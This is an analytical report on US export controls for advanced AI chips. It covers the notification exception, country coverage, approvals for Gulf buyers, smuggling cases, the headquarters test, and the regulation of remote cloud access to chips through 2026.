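BIS introduced NAC under the heading of "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities, but the exception also covers every data-centre chip in the lighter tier. The procedure for a sale to China is as follows:

1. **Check that the chip qualifies.** NAC covers all 3A090.b chips, the 3A090.a chips that aren't for data centres, and computers and boards that contain either kind.
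2. **Get a written purchase order.** Commercial samples don't need one, but sending a sample to China still requires a notice.
3. **File the notice** at least 25 calendar days before the shipment, through the website that BIS uses for licence applications. The exporter gives the model, TPP, performance density, quantity, value and expected use, names every party to the sale, and attaches the data sheet.
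4. **Wait for the review.** BIS examines the notice with the other agencies that handle export controls, and can tell the exporter at any point that the sale needs a licence.
5. **Look up the answer.** If BIS hasn't been in touch by day 25, its tracking system shows that day whether the exporter may use NAC. If so, it gives a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the customs filing.

The exporter therefore can't treat silence as consent, because it needs the number to ship.

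Meeting the technical conditions does not guarantee approval either. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would use the 25 days to check for national-security concerns as well as to confirm that a chip met the parameters. Such concerns might come from the type of chip, the quantity, the buyer or the use, and BIS would require a licence application if it found any. For the same reason, it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. NAC is therefore much closer to a fast licence application than to an ordinary licence exception.

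An approval applies only to the exporter that filed the notice, so two exporters that want to sell the same card to the same customer must each file. One notice can cover several shipments of the same items to the same user, provided that their total quantity and value stay within the amounts on the notice. An exporter that expects to sell 5,000 cards over a year can notify BIS of them all at the start and ship them in batches, with a purchase order for each batch, but it must file a new notice to ship any more.

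Three things stop the 25-day clock: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event such as extreme weather, and a failure of the processing system lasting several days. A funding lapse is a real risk for exporters, since the government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the whole review period.

Each notice can name only one final recipient and one end user, and BIS returns any notice that names more. A distributor can't be a party. These conditions suit the sale of a few hundred L40s to a known company, but they are almost impossible to meet for a gaming card, which Nvidia and its partners sell through distributors and shops to large numbers of people whose names they don't know. Nvidia could therefore use the procedure to export the RTX 4090 to China, but not to supply shops there. It probably designed the RTX 4090 D more because of this limit than because BIS might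 refuse a notice.

### Military buyers

An exporter can't use NAC if a rule about the buyer or the end use already requires a licence, for example because the buyer is on the Entity List. The only exception is the headquarters test, which NAC can satisfy. The original version also barred sales for military use or to military users.

In April 2024 BIS deleted the separate military bar, calling it redundant because the general rules on military buyers already required licences. This appears to conflict with its 2023 explanation that the bar applied in more countries than those rules did. If that explanation was right, deleting the bar opened the exception to some military buyers. BIS can still object during its review of sales that need a notice, so the change matters more in countries where exporters don't have to notify BIS and nobody checks the buyer in advance.

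### The April 2024 correction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the military bar in a set of corrections to the 2023 rule. The corrections took effect on 4 April 2024, and their main change to NAC was to split it in two. BIS kept the name NAC for exports that need a notice, which are those to Macau, to the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers exports of the same chips to other buyers in Groups D:1 and D:4, without a notice. ACA also covers transfers within China, so a company there can pass an RTX 4090 on to another without telling BIS, unless a rule about the new user requires a licence.

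The correction also settled how the rule applies when a Chinese company buys through a subsidiary in another country. Suppose an exporter wanted to send RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Vietnam is in D:1 but not D:5, and *US restricts China's access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted* (Tri Duc, 2023) reported that it was among the countries to which the 2023 rule extended the licence requirement.

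Under the 2023 text, the exporter had to notify BIS before exports "to Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". The cards were going to Vietnam, so on a literal reading no notice was due. BIS supported that reading when it wrote, in its explanation of the rule, that exports to D:1 and D:4 countries did not need notice. But another sentence in the exception referred companies headquartered in D:5 countries to the notification procedure "as applicable".

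In an answer published on 29 December 2023, BIS took the stricter view and required a notice for these companies "wherever located". But the same answer repeated that exports to D:1 and D:4 countries didn't need one, so an exporter to Baidu in Vietnam could cite it as a reason either to file a notice or not to. The regulation itself has required the notice since April 2024.

BIS called this a clarification, but it was a new obligation for exporters that had relied on the literal text. It was sensible, because without it a Chinese company could have avoided review by ordering cards for an office in Hanoi instead of Beijing.

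The correction also helped exporters in one respect. If the licence requirement comes from the headquarters test, BIS now reviews applications for NAC-eligible chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter in the Baidu example might therefore still have a reasonable chance of getting a licence after its notice fails.

### The forecast and the record

In the 2023 rule, BIS predicted that exporters would file 3,000 notices a year and spend a total of 950 hours on them, or 19 minutes each. BIS's estimate for the form is 29.4 minutes, which would bring the total to 1,470 hours. BIS expected the revised licence requirements to produce only about 200 licence applications a year, so it evidently thought notices would make up most of the new paperwork.

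There is little sign of notices on that scale. BIS began accepting them in November 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). In March 2024 the Census Bureau, which collects data on US exports, announced two customs codes for NAC, one for exports with a notice and one for those without. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported a spokesperson as saying that some exporters might already have been using the codes. That is weak evidence that exporters were using NAC, and it doesn't show whether any had shipped to China. No count of notices, approvals or refusals appears to be public.

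Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2023 that some chips needed licences and others advance notification, and that the company was working with customers in China and the Middle East to seek permission for some products. Three months later she said that the government had not granted Nvidia a licence for any restricted chips, according to Fortune (2024). By then, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to around 5%. Kress was talking about licences, so Nvidia may have received approvals under NAC that she didn't mention, but given the fall in China's share of revenue, they can't have been worth much.

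The closest case to a known outcome is AMD's. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear a weaker AI chip designed for China, and officials had said it was still too powerful to sell without a licence. That response is consistent with a failed notice, although AMD may have asked in some other way. Neither AMD nor Intel seems to have disclosed a notice or its result.

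Nvidia's product designs are better evidence of how useful the exception is. Nvidia could have made the H20 considerably faster, putting it in the lighter tier, and sold it under NAC. The ban on distributors might not have been an obstacle, since the large internet companies that bought H20s were known buyers placing large orders. Nvidia still chose a slower chip that needed no notice. A company planning to sell a million chips would not want each large order to depend on a review in which BIS could object to the quantity alone.

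The forecast of 3,000 was therefore probably much too high. BIS admitted in the 2023 rule that its 2022 forecast of 1,700 licence applications a year had also exceeded the actual number. If exporters filed few notices, BIS would get much less information about Chinese demand than it expected. The procedure may still have restricted what Nvidia sells, because the prospect of a review seems to have been enough to make the company design weaker chips.

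### The procedure in 2026

NAC is still in force. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions* still explained how to file a notice, with the same limits of six items and one end user. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, restated that companies with headquarters in D:5 countries need licences for advanced chips even when they are located elsewhere, unless one of a short list of exceptions, which includes NAC, is available.

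The exception has become less useful because the licence requirements of April 2025 apply to chips above a memory bandwidth limit, regardless of tier. The RTX 5090's bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s is well over that limit, so a notice is probably no longer enough to send one to China. The RTX 4090 is below the limit and can still qualify, but Nvidia has stopped making it.

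## Sales to the Gulf and other countries added in 2023

Until mid-2023, an exporter could send H100s to most buyers in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a licence, because the 2022 rule covered only China and Macau. That August, Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report that the US government now required licences for A100s and H100s going to certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. Nvidia did not name the countries or give the government's reason. Reuters reported that AMD had received a letter with a similar requirement. Two months later, the 2023 rule replaced these private instructions with a public requirement for most of the region.

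### The wider list of countries

BIS built its new list from three country groups it already used for other purposes (D:1, D:4 and D:5), excluding Israel and Cyprus, which are also in a group of friendly countries. Most of the 43 added countries are in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, according to CSET. For a few, such as Russia and Iran, the change had little practical effect because much broader US restrictions already applied to them.

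The revision mattered far more to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which were both in D:4, the missile-technology group. BIS's stated reason for adding countries was the risk of diversion to China, especially through countries with ties to Chinese AI, rather than anything to do with missiles.

There is some evidence of such ties. CSET found that, among the added countries, Chinese researchers co-wrote AI papers most often with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. But that ranking leaves out countries that BIS didn't add, so it can't show that the list contains China's closest partners. Joint papers are also weak evidence that a country's traders will resell chips. Using existing country groups spared BIS from accusing particular governments, and exporters already knew how to check them, but the resulting list fitted its purpose only loosely.

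### Two buyers in Saudi Arabia

Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial of license applications for sales to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. It would also presume denial for buyers in the other listed countries if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. It would presume approval for the remaining buyers in the other listed countries.

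CSET illustrated this with two cloud companies, OVHcloud of France and Alibaba of China. Suppose that each has a Saudi subsidiary and that each subsidiary orders H100s made in Taiwan. The exporter would work through the same questions for both:

1. **Is the chip controlled?** The H100 is a data-centre chip in the stricter tier, so NAC isn't available.
2. **Does US law cover a chip shipped from Taiwan?** It does, because BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the same list of countries.
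3. **Does the destination require a licence?** Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so it does.
4. **Where is the buyer's ultimate parent?** OVHcloud's is in France, so BIS presumes approval. Alibaba's is in China, so BIS presumes denial.

The licence requirement depends on the country, but the likely outcome depends mostly on who owns the buyer, so the two subsidiaries would probably get opposite answers even if their data centres were on the same street. This is sensible for a country with both trusted and distrusted buyers, although OVHcloud's subsidiary could still have rented its chips to Chinese customers.

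As of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews qualifying H200 sales to China itself case by case, an odd contrast with the presumptions.

A presumption of approval doesn't guarantee a licence or set a deadline for one. BIS and the other agencies can still ask questions, attach conditions or take a long time to decide, and Gulf buyers experienced all three.

### Assembly and testing

The longer list also affected companies with no customers in the added countries, because a chip often crosses several borders before anyone uses it. A US company might send processors to a plant in Vietnam for testing and then to a data centre in Texas. Vietnam is in D:1, so the first shipment would need a licence even though the chips would be used in the United States.

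BIS issued a temporary general licence, which authorises a class of transactions without individual applications. It allowed assembly, testing and similar work to continue in the added countries from 17 November 2023 until the end of 2025, giving companies two years to rearrange their supply chains or apply for individual licences.

By then the regulations already contained a more lasting replacement, but its status was uncertain. In January 2025 BIS had created a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing as part of a worldwide framework for AI chips. Four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, it was then unclear which parts remained valid. A company whose temporary licence expired on 31 December 2025 therefore had to rely on an exception from a framework that BIS had said it wouldn't enforce. In November 2026 BIS removed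 most of the framework but kept this exception.

### G42, Microsoft and the wait for licences

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the Gulf's most prominent buyer. As a UAE company, it qualified for the presumption of approval, but it had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024, the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42.

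G42 sided with the United States over China, saying that it was removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies backed the deal with security commitments to the US and UAE governments. The 2023 rule did not list steps that Gulf buyers had to take, but the US government could ask for such steps because G42 needed licences.

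Still, approvals were slow. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were holding back licences for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks of AI projects there. That September, BIS let data-centre operators apply for a review of their security and customers. If an operator passed, exporters could supply it without a licence for each order.

In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had approved the export of chips to a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to keep out certain people, including anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. Microsoft later said it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under licences from the Biden administration, and that in September 2025 the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more.

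The Microsoft licence shows that the presumption of approval could work, but the licence took over a year, and the operator was one of America's largest companies. For a buyer with less influence in Washington, a delay that long might have been as bad as a refusal.

### The worldwide framework of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace the country list with a licence requirement for the whole world. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers:

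- **Close allies:** 18 of them, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions.
- **Most other countries:** each had a ceiling of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which equals some 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards it, and approved data-centre operators had separate limits.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** BIS would continue to presume denial.

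A strong argument for the framework was that a worldwide requirement avoids having to guess which country will become the next route to China. If any uncontrolled country can become one, a list of suspect countries will always be out of date. The ceilings also addressed the concern that too much of the world's AI computing power might end up outside the United States and its allies.

But the middle tier included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, which the 2023 formula had deliberately exempted. Their governments had to accept limits that Washington had designed largely with China in mind. Companies would have faced more paperwork, and buyers would have had another reason to seek other suppliers.

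On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster notes protests from industry and US allies. President Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day to begin a Gulf tour that produced several large AI deals.

The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, but in practice the 2023 country coverage still applied. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement only for the D groups, with the usual exclusions, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes BIS's May 2026 guidance as clarifying that the pause had not suspended the headquarters test, which suggests that some exporters had believed for a year that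 it had.

### The approvals of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies.

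Nvidia's B300 processor has about 3.5 times the TPP of an H100, so 35,000 B300s are equivalent to roughly 124,000 H100s. That is 60 times the size of the cluster used to train DeepSeek-V3, and about two and a half times the three-year ceiling that the abandoned framework would have set for the whole of the UAE. The true figure could be twice as high, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with two B300 processors, and the department's phrase "Blackwell chips (GB300s)" doesn't make clear whether it was counting processors or modules.

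G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up projects such as Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that it is building for OpenAI. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) describes the sales as part of what he calls "Compute Diplomacy", in which access to American chips is part of a wider relationship. BIS presented the licence requirement for these countries in 2023 as protection against diversion, but by late 2025 the government was also using it to bargain. Bloomberg reported that the government had tied some earlier approvals for the UAE to matching Emirati investment in the United States.

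On 10 July 2026 BIS went further and moved the UAE out of D:4 and into A:5, the group of close partners. Under the 2023 formula, either step would have ended the licence requirement for the country. BIS instead kept the requirement by naming the UAE separately, then exempted a list of approved recipients:

- **UAE government agencies**, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **G42 and Core42**, a G42 subsidiary. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status.
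- **Certain American companies and their UAE subsidiaries**, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

The separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to these recipients, despite the exemption. Any other company in the UAE needs a licence or has to ask BIS to add it to the list.

If the worry is that a particular company will pass chips on, assessing companies makes more sense than controlling exports by country group. A few huge data centres with known owners are also easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which it describes as a global logistics hub.

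However, listing companies by name gives them a reason to seek favour. In the same rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Her criticism is hard to dismiss because BIS gave no security reason for singling out MGX.

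The July rule left Saudi Arabia in D:4, so Humain still depends on licences. But in October 2026 it added 84 megawatts of computing capacity to its deal with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reported that upheaval at Nvidia in November threatened to complicate both countries' plans.

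### Where the smuggling cases lead

If BIS extended the list to prevent diversion, the list should cover the countries through which chips have reached China. The best-known cases point to Southeast Asia, particularly Malaysia and Singapore, but neither country was on the list. The 2023 formula would have left Singapore off the list even if it had been in a D group, because it is in A:6.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that suppliers had sold to companies in Singapore and that then went to Malaysia. The law minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

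American prosecutors have made more specific allegations. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that about 400 A100s had arrived. The following month it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some exported and others only prepared for export. The guilty pleas are the strongest evidence from the three cases, since the other two rested on charges when announced.

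A much larger case became public in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive involved in diverting chips to China, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A week later, Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reported that the government was about to put Megaspeed, a Singapore chip firm, on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed's controlling shareholder is allegedly a spy for Beijing. The report relied on an unnamed source, and the spying allegation doesn't show whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, or how many.

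Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so estimates of total smuggling rely on indirect evidence. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At roughly $500,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same pace. This is less than half the think tank's median, but the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

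The range is too wide to show precisely how well the controls work, but the median of 140,000 chips would still be a serious leak. If all of them had been H100s, their combined TPP would have matched that of about 940,000 H20s, not far short of the million or more that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell to China legally that year.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's reported revenue is much weaker evidence of smuggling, although people often cite it. Customers there accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia said that many companies receive their invoices in Singapore, and that less than 2% of its revenue came from products shipped there.

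The cases do not quite show that BIS chose the wrong countries in 2023. Smugglers have good reason to avoid places where a sale needs a licence, so the requirement may have pushed trade out of the Gulf and into Southeast Asia, in which case the shortage of prominent Gulf cases is a sign of success. Alternatively, the Gulf may never have been an important route. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but both count against a fixed list, because smugglers either moved to countries outside it or were already there.

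The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took three years to extend the list of countries. In the meantime, Malaysia began in July 2025 to require permits for exports of American AI chips from its territory. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

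The same rule formally repealed the worldwide framework. The rules at the end of 2026 are therefore close to those of 2023. They still centre on the D groups, but add five countries by name and give the UAE special treatment. Exporters do not need a licence to sell to a buyer in the five new countries if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. This exemption protects the large American cloud companies, which have invested heavily in Malaysia and Singapore. The Texas company's guilty plea showed that companies with American headquarters can also break the law, so preventing violations will depend largely on whether BIS checks the reports.

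## Chinese companies' subsidiaries and data centres abroad

Before the 2023 rule took effect, Tencent's subsidiary in Germany could have bought H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, because the 2022 rule restricted chips going to China and Macau. Engineers in Shenzhen could then have trained a model on the H100s over the internet and downloaded it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from setting up servers elsewhere to continue training AI models. It wrote a control based on where the buyer is headquartered. Adding more countries to the list would have affected many buyers that BIS has no reason to restrict, including those in close US allies such as Germany. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to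 prevent circumvention.

### How the headquarters test works

The new control is in section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies in every country outside the D groups, including America's closest allies. An exporter needs a licence for a 3A090 chip, or a computer containing one, if it knows that the item is destined for a company whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in Macau or a D:5 country.

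Suppose Tencent's German subsidiary orders 1,000 H100s from an American supplier. The supplier must first trace the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. An intermediate holding company in the Netherlands or Singapore would make no difference, because the test applies to the ultimate parent. That parent, Tencent Holdings, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the sale needs a licence because the company's head office is in Shenzhen.

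CSET reads the control as applying when a company that fails the test is any party to the transaction, whether purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. Tencent therefore couldn't avoid the control by having a German dealer order the chips and deliver them to Tencent's subsidiary. A later resale within Germany would also need a licence, because the control covers transfers inside a country as well as exports.

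Finally, the control applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of these facts at the time of the sale. US export law defines the word broadly to include awareness of a high probability that the facts are true, which the authorities can infer from evidence that a company deliberately avoided finding out. CSET adds that what one employee knows counts as the knowledge of the whole firm. A supplier could not claim ignorance about a buyer called Tencent. If an unknown Frankfurt company with an undisclosed owner orders 1,000 H100s, the supplier takes a risk by not asking who owns it.

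It is less clear how BIS would judge the application. CSET expected case-by-case review for the German subsidiary and a presumption of denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. But BIS's April 2024 correction introduced case-by-case review for chips that qualify for the notification procedure, which would have been pointless if H100s were already reviewed that way. BIS would therefore probably refuse the application.

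### Headquarters and ownership

BIS could have used a test of ownership instead, for example by restricting any company that is at least half Chinese-owned. This would have produced odd results for Chinese companies with large foreign shareholders. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company with a South African parent. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, says that global investors own about 60% of it. An ownership test might have missed ByteDance, which the headquarters test clearly covers.

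The headquarters test has the opposite weakness. If three Chinese companies each own 20% of a data-centre company run from Singapore, together they own a majority, but none is obviously its parent. The headquarters test probably would not restrict the company, although a test that added their shares together would.

In September 2025 BIS applied an ownership test to the Entity List, extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on the list. It suspended the change six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. An ownership threshold is easier to apply than a headquarters test when the share register is accurate, but owners can sell just enough shares to get below it.

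BIS did not define "headquarters" in the 2023 rule and asked for comments on how to do so. A company might have its registered office in one country, its chief executive in a second and most of its engineers in a third. Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in China, moved its head office to Singapore in 2025. After such a move, a company should no longer count as headquartered in China if the new office runs it, but it should if the founders have only rented an office and changed the address on their contracts. Exporters have no stated criteria for telling these cases apart.

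Joint ventures raise a similar difficulty with "ultimate parent". If a venture has two equal owners, one in Beijing and one in Tokyo, neither controls it alone. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is close to this case. A joint venture holds about two thirds of its shares, and that venture belonged 50.1% to Ooredoo of Qatar and 49.9% to CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. If a simple majority determines the parent, Indosat's parent is Qatari, but a transfer of 0.2 percentage points from Ooredoo to CK Hutchison would make it Chinese.

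Holding companies can also hide a customer's Chinese ownership. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and that its engineers had carried the training data there in suitcases full of hard drives. The data centre wanted to deal with a local company, so the Chinese company registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. An exporter that checked only the immediate parent would not have found the Chinese company behind it.

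### Renting the chips instead

The Malaysian case involved a rental, and the headquarters test did not cover rentals. Export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company rents computing power, the chips stay in the provider's building, and only the customer's data and results travel. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. BIS's attempts to clarify how its rules apply to such services date back to 2009, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm.

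So if BIS refused a licence for the 1,000 H100s, Tencent's subsidiary could rent the same number from an American cloud company in the same city. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023. A year's use would cost about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it calculated its training costs.

Renting chips can differ very little from buying them. A provider may buy chips because one Chinese customer has promised to rent all of them for years. That customer gets almost everything an owner would, except the right to move the hardware. If the customer also controlled the building and the machines, it would start to look like the end user, and the headquarters test might apply.

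Chinese companies have used rental on a large scale:

- **ByteDance's budget.** The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on computing abroad, more than the $5.5 billion it had set aside for AI chips in China.
- **Training in Southeast Asia.** In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, mostly under leases from non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 that April.
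- **Indosat.** The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for roughly $100 million. The customer was INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai.
- **ByteDance in Malaysia.** In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s there through a company called Aolani Cloud.

The last of these is by far the largest. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the planned cluster would have roughly 40 times the peak arithmetic performance of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. These are press reports, some of them about plans, and they don't show how many chips ByteDance was using at any given time. But they are consistent with each other, and the companies had little reason to hide arrangements that were generally considered legal.

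McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal at Nvidia, was also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Remote access alone would not necessarily have broken the rules of the time, but sending the chips to China would have.

### Attempts to regulate rental before November 2026

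The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew about the remote access gap when it wrote the 2023 rule, which asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further regulation, including a duty to check who their customers are. CSET expected remote access to be one of the main subjects of the next year's update, but BIS did not require licences for it until 2026.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department made the first formal proposal, which would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. It would not have prohibited rentals, and it would not have covered non-American companies that own their chips, such as Indosat. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the department does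 not appear to have finalized either requirement.

The abandoned worldwide framework of January 2025 would have taken a different approach by controlling the weights of certain advanced models, which a company takes home after training abroad.

In May 2025, BIS tried again by issuing guidance on the existing rules. It warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The warning applied only if they also knew that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters would rarely know that about a general-purpose chatbot, so ordinary commercial rentals could continue.

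Congress meanwhile considered giving BIS clearer powers. The House passed one version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. On 12 January 2026, Representative Mike Lawler moved to suspend the rules and pass a new version, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This procedure requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill passed by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS require licences for remote access, as it does for exports, and punish violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the power would depend on a finding that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

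The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 20 February, ARI's open letter, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), urged senators to prioritise a companion bill from Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden. IAPS's think-tank brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supported the aim but argued that the Senate text defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since.

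A second, much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had introduced it in June. The bill might help a provider that suspects misuse but worries about breaching a customer's confidentiality, but it would not stop a provider that is willing to keep serving the customer.

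The prospect of legislation seems to have increased demand in the short term. On 12 November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies trying to get capacity before Washington acted. By then the bill had been before the Senate for ten months, which is far more notice than BIS usually gives.

### Whether to allow rental

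People who want rental to remain allowed point out that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. It stays outside China, and the provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access the same day. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, that control is permanently lost. Rental also brings in money for American companies and their partners. If Chinese customers can't rent from them, some will turn to Chinese cloud companies or Huawei's chips, and others to smugglers.

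CSET expected the headquarters test to put Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent at a disadvantage against Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the world cloud market, because the Chinese companies would have trouble buying good chips. A ban on renting to Chinese customers would return some of that business to the Chinese companies. It would also require providers to investigate the ownership of many customers, most of whom use the cloud for harmless purposes such as running a shop or a game.

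Gottheimer complained that China could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with advanced chips, and a company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns.

The best argument for rental is that the provider can cut customers off. This stops a company from running a chatbot on the rented chips, but a company that has finished training a model can keep the model. At 8 bits per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 occupy 671 gigabytes, which fit on one ordinary hard drive. The provider can't take them back, and it may never have known what the customer was training, because cloud companies normally don't inspect their customers' work.

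For large training runs, the case for restricting rental is stronger than the case against it. If Chinese companies can't buy 36,000 B200s but can rent them for years, the headquarters test achieves little beyond changing who owns the hardware. The case against restriction is stronger for small customers, because they gain little military capability from a few dozen chips and checking them all would be expensive.

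### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new rule into force on 19 November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. The rule requires a licence to supply 3A090 chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that fail the headquarters test. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of the existing control on buyers.

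The rule avoids relying on BIS's doubtful authority over cloud services by applying the licence requirement to the chips. BIS regulates the export of chips to the data centre and later changes in how they are used, but does not license the rental itself. A Malaysian operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance would therefore need a licence at that point, even if someone else had imported the chips.

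"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP across the chips that such customers can use, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The Indosat purchase would be about seven times this threshold, the 36,000 B200s in Malaysia more than 100 times, and DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s 2.7 times.

The limit caps computing power but not how long a company can rent it. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 758 H800s could complete the main stage of training DeepSeek-V3 in just under five months. A company could therefore stay within the limit and train a model close to the best in the world at the end of 2024. Matching the best models of 2026 would be much harder because they take far more computation.

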